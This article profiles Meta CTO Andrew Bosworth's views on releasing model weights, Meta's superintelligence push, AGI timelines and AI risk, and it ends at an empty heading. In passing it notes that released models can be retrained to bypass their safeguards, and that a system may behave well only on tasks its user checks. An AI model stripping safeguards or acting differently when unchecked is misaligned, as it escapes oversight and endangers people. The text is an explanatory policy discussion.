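# Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, on open AI models, superintelligence and risk

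## Bosworth's role at Meta and where his views are recorded

Andrew Bosworth, widely known as Boz, is the chief technology officer (CTO) of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2023 he has talked about artificial intelligence in interviews, on podcasts and in question sessions on Instagram. He often discusses whether a company should let anyone download its AI models, how Meta should pursue what it calls superintelligence, and how to weigh the risks of AI against the competition to build it. Meta has a large stake in all three. It released its Llama language models for download between 2023 and 2025. Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025.

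### Career

Bosworth studied at Harvard in a programme on mind, brain and behaviour, where he concentrated on computational neurobiology. As an undergraduate teaching fellow, he helped to teach an AI course, through which he met Mark Zuckerberg, then a student and later the founder of Facebook. The course covered neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie nearly all current AI. In Semafor's *Meta’s CTO on how the generative AI craze has spurred the company* (2023), Bosworth recalled the course teaching in 2004 that they "were once promising, but then known to be useless technology". He added that neural networks now run the world.

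Bosworth joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. He says Zuckerberg had told a recruiter he needed someone who knew AI, and the recruiter knew one such person. Bosworth wrote the system that ranked posts in News Feed, the stream users see when they open Facebook, while Chris Cox, now Meta's chief product officer, designed what users saw. The ranking system used heuristics, rules that engineers write by hand, whereas a modern system would learn its rules from data. Bosworth thinks it was probably the first AI the company shipped, though he told Semafor to take the origin story with a grain of salt.

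Since then he has worked mostly on products and business. According to Meta's official biography, he also built Messenger and Groups, and later ran the advertising group while its annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion in five years. In 2017 he set up Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, and he still runs it. He became Meta's CTO in 2022, according to the investor and writer Matthew Ball (*Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse, VR/AR, AI*). The US Army Reserve commissioned him in 2025 as a lieutenant colonel in Detachment 201, a unit of executives who advise the army on modernisation.

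Bosworth has acknowledged that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, caught Meta unprepared. He told Semafor that the company had known for three or four years that large language models mattered, but that they "still felt like infrastructure". "For all of that belief, it still snuck up on us," he said. He said machine learning at Meta had long been improving by only a quarter or half a percent a year.

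The surprise changed his division's plans. Reality Labs had assumed it would need to sell glasses for years and collect narrow data from them before an AI assistant could be useful, but a language model didn't need that data. Bosworth's team had designed the Ray-Ban Meta glasses around a camera, music and calls, and decided to add an assistant only about six months before he spoke to Semafor. By the time of the interview, he considered it the glasses' best feature. He has therefore approached AI from early on as someone with a device that could use it.

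### Meta's models and the vocabulary

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. It can also release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

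Meta and Bosworth call this "open source". Many programmers reserve that phrase for software that comes with everything needed to rebuild it and with no limits on who may use it. Llama 2 did have a limit, and Bosworth confirmed to Semafor that the largest companies, a half dozen or a dozen of them, had to reach an arrangement with Meta before using it.

Llama began at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research group. Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, at first to researchers only, then Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. After Llama 4's lukewarm reception, Zuckerberg rebuilt the team.

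The successors carry the name Muse, which Meta uses both for models and for an app:

- Muse Spark, a language model, came out in the first half of 2026, and version 1.1 followed on 9 July.
- The Muse app, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, opened in the United States on 8 September. Witman cites an estimate of more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.
- Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, was available by 24 September. Meta made it from Muse Spark by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.
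- Muse Wonder arrived on 12 October. It is the first model from the rebuilt team that Meta calls frontier-class, meaning on a level with the best in the world.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people can disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently.

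In a June 2025 memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg set out a vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta uses this phrase to mean a very capable assistant that knows its user and serves that user's goals. In July 2026, Bosworth described the idea to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz as bringing "tremendous, specific capability to bear, not just general intelligence", for the products Meta builds (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*). An executive could promise this kind of product and still think superintelligence in the usual sense is a long way off.

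Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Bosworth uses the word more narrowly, calling a tool aligned if it does what its user wants. The two senses agree in most everyday cases but diverge when a system satisfies its user on every task the user checks and behaves differently elsewhere, or when the user wants something that harms other people.

### What he runs and what he does not

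Alexandr Wang, not Bosworth, runs the laboratory that trains Meta's leading models. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. The new organisation absorbed FAIR and the existing teams for foundation models and AI products, and Meta soon split it into four groups. According to Capital Brief, which drew on a memo reported by Bloomberg, Wang took direct charge of TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), the group responsible for the large language models.

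Bosworth's own AI duties took shape in the spring of 2026. In early March, Meta set up an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a Reality Labs vice president who reports to Bosworth. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* describes two teams, one for interfaces and tools and one for tasks, data collection and evaluations. They work alongside Wang's lab to build what Saba calls "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The organisation's unusually flat structure, with up to 50 people per manager, is the subject of LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026).

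Later that month Meta also put Bosworth in charge of getting its workforce to use AI, according to Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026). Employees' use of AI tools already counted in their performance reviews.

Bosworth now leads what Meta's biography of him calls the Agent Transformation Accelerator, or ATA. Its remit covers using AI agents to change how Meta works and speeding up improvements to the company's core models. He had the title by 28 May 2026, when it appeared in the notes to an episode of his podcast, Boz To The Future. He told Kantrowitz in July that the applied AI team is one of the groups inside ATA. Kantrowitz read him a complaint from a source for the magazine Wired, who had called the applied AI operation "literally the gulag".

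Press accounts differ on how the new arrangement affected Wang's position. NDTV reported that Wang had lost direct control of responsibilities including engineering teams, data pipelines and the oversight of two planned models, code-named Avocado and Mango. Its sources at Meta denied that the company was scaling back his role. NDTV also repeated a New York Times report that Wang was at odds with Bosworth and Cox. These anonymous accounts of an internal rivalry establish little about who decides what. The reporting lines are better documented, because they come from memos and from Meta itself.

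His authority on AI is therefore uneven. His groups supply data and tests that improve the models, and his hardware division puts the models into glasses, so when he talks about what those products will do, he is describing his own plans. He is well informed about the training of frontier models, but Wang is responsible for that work. Like anyone in his position, he also has an interest in saying that the product matters more than the model, because that view favours the part of Meta he runs.

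### The record and how far to trust it

Most of Bosworth's direct statements about AI are in three long interviews. Semafor published the first, an edited conversation, on 20 December 2023. It is the fullest early statement of his views on open release and AGI, and he gave it while Meta was still benefiting from the success of Llama 2.

The second is an episode of the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, released on 24 April 2025. It came out less than three weeks after Llama 4 and two months before Zuckerberg created the superintelligence lab. The setting was friendly, since the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008. The transcript on the podcast directory Podchaser is machine-generated and has visible errors. Podchaser's *What Comes After Mobile?* (2025) opens with the line "Is there a better way I think there is?", which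 runs a question and its answer together. The meaning is usually still clear, but exact wording from this interview needs checking against the audio.

Kantrowitz published the third interview, lightly edited for length and clarity, in his newsletter Big Technology on 9 July 2026. He pressed Bosworth harder than the other hosts did, first asking why Meta had no leading model despite having so much computing power and so many researchers. Bosworth answered after the reorganisation but before the Muse app and Muse Wonder, so his confidence that Meta would catch up was still a forecast.

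Ball's interview, from June 2024, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs*, from later that year, deal mainly with headsets and glasses. The journalist Alex Heath interviewed Bosworth before an audience at Davos in January 2026. In *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model*, Heath reports that the first model made under Wang had just gone to Meta's staff for internal use, and that Bosworth called the early feedback "tremendous". Bosworth also hosts his own podcast, where he mostly gets his guests to talk.

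In all of these he moves between "we" for Meta and "I" for himself, sometimes within one answer. He told Semafor, "We don't open source everything," which describes company practice. A few minutes later he said that others may believe language models lead to AGI, "But I don't," which is plainly a personal opinion. Zuckerberg and Wang have given their own views elsewhere, including in a long joint interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, and working with them doesn't mean that Bosworth agrees with them.

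Bosworth's short remarks are harder to use as evidence. He regularly answers questions from the public in Instagram Stories, which disappear after a day unless he saves them, so many answers survive only if a reporter wrote them down. Short press reports often omit the setting. EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation*, from 4 December 2026, paraphrases his view that Apple trails its competitors in data, computing resources, talent and models, without quoting a full sentence or saying where he spoke. His comments to employees also reach the public through reporters. Stan (2026), in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*, reported that he wanted the time AI saves to go into building more products, and that he called a question about extra holiday "very dumb". A phrase like that is better evidence of his temper than of a considered position.

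On 24 September 2026, Bosworth discussed extinction, AGI, alignment and open release on a podcast. The available account is a Chinese-language article by 张 (Zhang), *Meta CTO解释Muse* ("Meta's CTO explains Muse"), on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article does not identify the podcast, and no original recording or transcript has been found. It was not Bosworth's own podcast, whose nearest episode appeared on 25 September and was a conversation about wearable devices with Aparna Chennapragada, a Meta colleague.

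The article puts many of his remarks in quotation marks, but they are Chinese translations of spoken English. Translating them back would produce sentences he may never have said, so they can only be paraphrased. The article also reports that Bosworth cited a Dartmouth conference of the 1970s at which researchers expected general AI within ten years, but the famous Dartmouth meeting took place in 1956. The error may be the reporter's or Bosworth's. Bosworth sometimes gets history wrong, as when he told Kantrowitz that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart left NASA to start the Stanford Research Institute, which existed before Engelbart joined it. The September remarks are broadly consistent with what he told Semafor in 2023, which makes the article credible on his general positions, though not a reliable guide to how strongly he expressed them.

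## His case for releasing model weights

In 2023, Bosworth argued that releasing weights had practical benefits for an engineering company. He added a commercial argument in 2025, and by September 2026 he was talking about who should hold power over AI. Meta's practice also changed over those years, but not always in line with his arguments.

### What outside developers give back

When Bosworth joined Facebook in 2006, the site ran largely on free software. He told Semafor in 2023 that the programming language PHP, the database MySQL and the caching system Memcached helped such a small staff do so much. Meta later released software of its own, including PyTorch, a toolkit that engineers across the industry use to build neural networks. Outsiders speed up Meta's own code and write PyTorch tools that Meta wants. Many of the engineers Meta might hire already know PyTorch.

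He expected Llama to work the same way. Developers had downloaded it 100 million times by December 2023, and he wanted it to remain "the center of gravity for a large community of builders". He said publishing also helped FAIR's research, because outsiders quickly tested its results and built on them, and FAIR used their improvements in its next papers.

The comparison with PyTorch is limited, because a programmer can correct a line of PyTorch and send the correction back, but nobody can fix a model's weights that way, and downloading a model does not improve it. Meta mostly gets back knowledge and tools from a released model, some of them valuable. An outside programmer wrote llama.cpp in 2023 to run Llama on ordinary computers, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists it among the programs that can run the large model Meta released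 in October 2026.

Semafor also asked whether Mixtral, an open model from the French start-up Mistral, competed with Llama. Bosworth said the Llama team wanted to win, but that if it lost, "your punishment is you get to use a better model". That is true only when the winner publishes its weights, and by 2026 the companies with the strongest models did not. Some open models were better than Meta's, but they were mostly Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese models that would have beaten the best Western open models if not for two American releases that October. Meta had meanwhile rebuilt its laboratory and nearly doubled its capital spending, so it was evidently not content to use someone else's model.

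### Small labs, and a history that doesn't hold

Bosworth made two further arguments on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in April 2025. One was that "the biggest contributions aren't going to come from big labs". His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that he said had innovated under pressure, including in memory architectures. If he is right, a large company gains by publishing, because small labs can build on what it releases and it can use what they find.

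The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026 Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, came close enough to the American frontier to alarm Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly attributes this to industrial-scale distillation of American models, and the company has accused DeepSeek of the practice (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Some of the progress that small labs appear to have made may therefore be copied from large ones. But distillation doesn't produce a new memory architecture, so this objection weakens Bosworth's general claim more than his particular example.

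He also told the podcast that when Meta released Llama, "every major model had been open source", and that everything else closed afterwards. This is wrong, because OpenAI launched GPT-3, the best-known language model of its day, in June 2020 without releasing the weights. It offered the model only through an interface, more than two and a half years before Llama 1 came out. Bosworth's account better fits the years before GPT-3, when Google published the weights of its language model BERT and OpenAI eventually published those of GPT-2. Meta released Llama when developers were already moving towards closed models, which arguably makes its decision more notable than he made it sound.

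### Commoditizing the complement

Bosworth's second argument in that interview was commercial. He called open release "a classic case of commoditizing your complements". A complement is a product that makes another product more valuable, as petrol does for cars. To commoditize it is to make it available from so many sellers that none of them can charge much for it. When petrol gets cheaper, people want more cars. By this argument, cheaper AI models increase demand for Meta's apps.

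Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI assistant inside WhatsApp brings Meta $10 a year in advertising for each user. A rival rents Meta the model behind it for $6 per user, which leaves Meta with $4. Of the $6, $2 pays for computing and $4 is the rival's margin.

Then somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. Any hosting company can now run it, and competition pushes the price towards the $2 that the computing costs. At that price Meta keeps $8 per user, which leaves it $400 million a year better off across 100 million users. It can also add features that bring in only $3 per user, which would have lost money at the old price. A start-up can get the same model for $2, but it has no product like WhatsApp to put it in. Bosworth said that competitors with the same model "still can't build our products".

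The example also exposes a gap in the argument. If Meta already has an equally good model of its own, it pays only the $2 for computing whether it publishes the weights or not. Any benefit from publishing them has to come from something else. For instance, outside engineers might cut the running cost to $1.50, or free competition might take away income that rivals would have spent on challenging Meta's apps. But Meta also gives up whatever it could have earned by selling access to the model. That loss was small in the Llama years, when Meta sold little AI. It is larger now because developers can get Meta's most capable models through its paid interface, according to the company's announcement of Muse Wonder.

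By July 2026 Bosworth was using a version of the argument that doesn't depend on releasing weights. He told Kantrowitz that Meta's developers worked with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as well as its own, and that there was "no reason not to" rent. But he said renting makes economic sense only for a company with a competitive model of its own, which puts "a real backstop on how much rent somebody can charge you".

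In the invented example, suppose Meta's private model costs $2 to run and is slightly worse than the rival's, so the assistant brings in $9 instead of $10. Meta would keep $7 by using its own model, so it would pay the rival at most $3. The rival's price falls from $6 to $3 even though nobody has published anything.

In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg had worried about the same dependence and proposed open models as the solution. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him as wanting to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". Two years later, Bosworth's solution was for Meta to have a good model of its own, whether open or closed.

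### Who should hold the power

On the September 2026 podcast that 张 reported, Bosworth argued that putting AI in the hands of a few companies would not sustain a society in the long run, and he endorsed Zuckerberg's August essay on the subject. He traced the idea to Facebook's early mission of giving people power and making the world more open and connected, and considered giving people power the most basic of these aims.

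That ordering matters because a company can give people power without giving them weights, as a free app does in one sense. Weights give people more independence, since nobody can withdraw them, raise their price or watch what users do with them. Releasing them also spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open model, runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Muse Spark Open is much bigger. For home use, Meta suggests two Apple desktop machines with a terabyte of memory between them, and only a handful of companies can train anything like it.

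Bosworth's commercial argument is also in some tension with his argument against concentration. Cheap models help Meta because it has billions of users whom a start-up can't reach, so Meta's gain itself depends on one kind of concentration. A reader can accept his case against concentration and still doubt that Meta is the company to end it. The full title of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

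### His exceptions, and the phrase "open source"

Bosworth has never said that Meta should publish everything. In 2023 he said Meta withheld some work because of the data behind it or "because of the safety of it". He also defended excluding the largest companies from the ordinary Llama 2 licence, saying Meta had to worry about free riders. The exclusion applied to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which meant Meta's biggest rivals and few others.

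That exclusion is one reason Llama is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, accepts a licence only if it does not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. Llama's user limit discriminates against a group, and Meta's list of forbidden uses discriminates against fields of use, however sensible the individual prohibitions are. In 2024 the Initiative added a definition for AI systems. It also requires developers to publish their training code and describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and Meta did not do this for Llama.

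Muse Glimmer comes closer because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a licence the Initiative approves. But The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that users don't get everything that went into making it.

The terms for Muse Spark Open are tighter. According to Lambert, a company that builds the model into its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if the company's total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Thousands of firms exceed that limit, so Bosworth's earlier defence, that the limit affects only a half dozen or a dozen very large companies, no longer applies. Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may train other models on them, a practice known as distillation. Yet in August Zuckerberg had defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can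 observe".

### The case against release

The main objection is that a developer can't take weights back. Amodei made it in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, writing of open weights that "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage". A company that runs its own model can spot an abusive customer, close the account or patch a weakness overnight, but it can't do any of this with copies of weights it has published. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can also retrain a released model to bypass its built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 likewise found that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute that summarised it.

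Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban, so his position is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he says it makes no difference to that danger whether the weights are public. His secondary concern is misuse, for example in biology, where an attacker might move quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Critics quoted by The Next Web point out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models. Meta has an interest on the other side.

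When Semafor told Bosworth in 2023 that some researchers thought open release was irresponsible, he called much of the anxiety "pretty misplaced" and said language models were like an associative database, without agency, reasoning or the ability to plan. That answers the fear that a model will act on its own, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about misuse, because a person who misuses a model supplies the intention and needs the model only to be competent. Bosworth was also judging the models of 2023, and Meta later built Muse Spark Open for long tasks and multi-step reasoning.

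Zuckerberg has given a fuller answer than Bosworth. He argued in 2024 that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, could use the same models to police smaller bad actors. A critic from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Zuckerberg repeated his argument in Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and said of biological risk that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. That plan is workable for a closed model, but with an open model Meta can only apply the adjustment to the next release.

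There are good arguments on Bosworth's side too, including some he hasn't made. Meta signed a July 2026 industry letter warning that "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Lambert also ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two earlier Chinese open models, so Meta's release probably added little to what a determined attacker could already download. That second argument only works for a model that trails others, so it can't justify publishing the most capable model in the world. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

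### Principle or strategy

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). On 30 July 2025, in an essay on personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (2025) described this as a retreat. The first Muse Spark, released the following year, was closed. In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon", which implies that Meta had stopped and would still hold some models back.

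| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | First half of 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Public, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Public, Meta's own licence with commercial limits |

Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Meta gave it extra safety training because the company can't supervise copies of the model. When Meta released it, the company already had a version 1.3 and had launched Muse Wonder three days earlier. Meta is releasing good models but keeping its best ones closed. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Alexandr Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

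One would expect this pattern from a company worried about misuse, but also from one that has started to sell its best model and gives away older ones to win back developers. Fortune (2026) suggested in August that Meta might have returned to openness to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Bosworth said in 2025 that Meta's belief in open research and its business model were "totally in sync", with "no conflict". As long as the two agreed, nobody could tell which one determined Meta's decisions. Muse Wonder is the first hard case, and Meta's decision fit its business interests, although safety may have been a reason for the same decision. Bosworth has committed himself to less than Zuckerberg did. He told Semafor in 2023 that Meta tries to release its work "all else being equal", and by 2026 he was ranking openness below the power it is supposed to give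 people. On that evidence, he regards openness as a good default that Meta can set aside when safety or the price of a model gives it reason to.

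## Meta's superintelligence effort and how near he thinks AGI is

Meta began to keep the weights of its best models private after Llama 4, the model with which it had hoped to overtake closed labs. Willison (2025) quotes Zuckerberg telling investors in January 2025 that Meta's goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Zuckerberg added that the reasoning models were "looking good". Llama 4 came out that April but did not become the leading model.

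### Why Meta fell behind

Bosworth gave his fullest explanation to Kantrowitz in July 2026. He said a laboratory needs some people building the base model, others developing the next increment, and a third group looking for entirely new approaches. To make Llama 3 as good as it could be, Meta used up the ideas the third group had been saving for later models. That "unwittingly killed the pipeline", he said, and when Meta came to build Llama 4, it had far less exploratory work under way than other laboratories did.

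He said this left Meta behind on two techniques, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can use more computing on harder problems and catch some of its own mistakes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, which reduces the computing needed to run a very large model.

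Meta adopted the second technique, mixture-of-experts, but late. The Llama 4 version called Maverick had about 400 billion weights and used 17 billion of them at a time. Semafor had asked Bosworth about a rival's mixture-of-experts model sixteen months before Llama 4's release. Meta was further behind on reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Llama 4 came out seven months later without one.

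His explanation is frank for a serving executive, since he blames management ("we weren't focused enough on it") rather than bad luck. He doesn't explain why a company with Meta's money had so few exploratory projects that one model could use them all up.

At Davos in January 2026, Bosworth criticised Llama 4 itself more than the process behind it, telling Heath that the model had been a letdown, with no clear character of its own and nothing at which it excelled (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*). He was more hopeful about the first models from Wang's lab, which he called "very good" at a press briefing. *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes him as saying the team was "basically six months into the work, not quite even". *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months* (The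 Decoder) adds his caution that much work remained in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a usable one. He also called 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year".

Much of that chaos came from Zuckerberg's response to Llama 4. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had until then treated AI as "one of our bets". Afterwards it became "foundational to the entire company", and Zuckerberg "went founder mode", taking charge in person as a start-up founder would. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. It then spent nine months rebuilding its methods for training models from scratch, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

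### An assistant that knows its user

Zuckerberg explained what the money was for in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He argued that other companies wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta would give each person an assistant that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". He predicted that people's main computing devices would be glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

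Bosworth describes the same product in a device engineer's terms. He told Kantrowitz that the important quantity is the "bit rate" between a person and a machine, meaning how quickly information passes between them. Autocorrect raises it a little by guessing the word a typist meant, and a QR code raises it by saving someone from typing a web address. An AI that understands ordinary speech and can see what its user sees would raise it much further. He doesn't regard this as merging with AI and wants "a very clear separation" between people and AI.

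On the September podcast that 张 reported on, Bosworth illustrated the problem with the button that closes a window on a PC. If the pointer misses it by one pixel, nothing happens, even though a baby watching the screen could tell what the user wanted. He wants computers to respond to what the user intends.

His examples of what such an assistant would do are modest. He wants to ask for his usual toast without installing the toaster's app. When Kantrowitz imagined asking the Meta AI app to find a five-kilometre race and sign him up, Bosworth replied that ideally it would already know Kantrowitz was training. He admitted that the technology is still "too fussy". He built an agent for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat, but she never uses it and instead asks him to do things, which he then asks the agent to do.

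Knowing the user also conflicts with protecting the user's privacy. 张 describes a private mode in which Meta's servers process encrypted requests inside a sealed part of the machine, which even their operators can't inspect, and keep no record. Bosworth conceded that in this mode the assistant can't remember earlier sessions. He thinks this is worthwhile for sensitive subjects, but those are often the subjects on which an assistant would most need to know the user well.

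### How much intelligence the product needs

Bosworth told Kantrowitz that "the era of the monolithic model", in which one model does everything, ended around the launch of Llama 3. He calls products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex harnesses, meaning software that passes each task to whichever model suits it. He therefore thinks a company should have one very intelligent and expensive model, use it sparingly, and distil it into cheaper, faster ones for everything else. "Human tasks don't have infinite intelligence demands," he said, and many need only ordinary intelligence.

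He concludes that "the model itself isn't the value". In his view, a company also needs a product, a way to distribute it and a good experience for consumers, and he said most of Meta's competitors, including Google, have only one of the four. Google is a poor example because it makes leading models and can put them into Android and its search engine, which together reach about as many people as Meta's apps do.

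The claim about ordinary intelligence is stronger, at least if one counts tasks, because a capable human assistant could easily do most of what people ask an AI assistant to do. But the most frequent tasks aren't always the most valuable. Someone might ask for a hundred reminders for every question about a rare illness, and still care most about the answer to that question. Bosworth allows for this by keeping an expensive model in reserve. Whether the model or the product is worth more depends on how often people will need that model and what they will pay for it.

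Superintelligence usually refers to how far a system exceeds human ability. Most of what Bosworth describes doesn't meet that definition, because personal superintelligence, as he explains it, depends mostly on how well a system fits one person. He compares it to a newly hired personal assistant who needs time to learn the job. Zuckerberg promised more in Meta's August 2026 essay, where he wrote that within a few years people would use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" to make discoveries, and that invention would be its greatest contribution. That requires AI to surpass people, whereas Bosworth's version could succeed with models not much better than those of 2026, provided that Meta makes them easy enough to use.

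In April 2026 Meta began recording how its own staff used their computers, to train AI assistants to operate computers themselves. Its Model Capability Initiative captured keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and occasional screenshots on the work computers of employees in the United States. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people supervise and correct them. He told staff that they could not opt out, in the same week that Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that it would train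 their replacements. Meta suspended the programme in June, after an engineer discovered that staff across the company could access the data. Bosworth admitted to employees that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review, Futurism reported. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he blamed a researcher who had put data in the wrong place, and insisted that there was "no breach". He also said that the programme had gathered too much of the same behaviour, whereas models learn more from variety. He still defended the idea in July as "genius" for capturing rare kinds of behaviour, according to the summary in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026). In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it returned. Bosworth's answers address how Meta handled the data but not the fear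 of replacement, which his own memo makes reasonable.

### From "associative database" to scaling laws

Bosworth can be sceptical about AGI without undermining Meta's product if most of it needs only ordinary intelligence, and he was sceptical before Meta had such a product to sell. In 2023 he told Semafor that he thought of a language model as "an associative database", a store that returns whatever is linked to the cue it receives. He credited the general view to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He said language models could not reason or plan, had no theory of the world or of other minds, and were not "on a path to having those things".

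Bosworth said that larger models were already bringing diminishing returns and that a language model "taken to the absolute limit" would still not be AGI. He suspected some people in Silicon Valley of talking up the danger of their work to take credit for its power.

By July 2026 he was telling Kantrowitz, "I really believe in scaling laws." Under these laws, which researchers have measured in training, a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as a developer adds computing power, data and weights. He expected "raw model intelligence" to keep growing with computing power.

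This need not be a reversal, because a scaling law itself implies diminishing returns. The error typically falls as a power of the computing used. If the power is −0.05 and the error starts at 1, ten times the computing brings it down to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79 and a thousand times to 0.71. Each step uses ten times as much computing as the one before and reduces the error by slightly less. Both "diminishing returns" and "continued progress" accurately describe this curve.

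His conclusion from the curve changed. In 2023 he cited diminishing returns as a reason not to worry about where language models were heading. In 2026, with Meta spending well over $100 billion that year, he cited continued growth as a reason to expect better models. Neither remark shows how close AGI is, because the curve describes prediction error, and a small fall in that error can make a large difference to what a model can do.

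On the September podcast, Bosworth still said AGI was a long way off. According to 张, he argued that people in AI have repeatedly believed they had nearly solved the problem, as they did at the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. History partly supports him. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both attended, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine years.

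But experts have also underestimated AI. In 2004 Bosworth himself was teaching Harvard students that neural networks were useless. Such bad forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, including distant ones. Bosworth gave no date, and no test for whether AGI had arrived.

LeCun still holds the view Bosworth borrowed from him. He left Meta in November 2025 to start his own company, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's exclusive focus on language models contributed to his decision. At Davos he argued that these models succeed because "language is easy" but still can't handle the physical world, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot. Bosworth shares LeCun's doubts about AGI while helping to run the strategy LeCun rejected. These positions are consistent, because a language model may be well worth building even if it never leads to AGI.

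### Wang's warning

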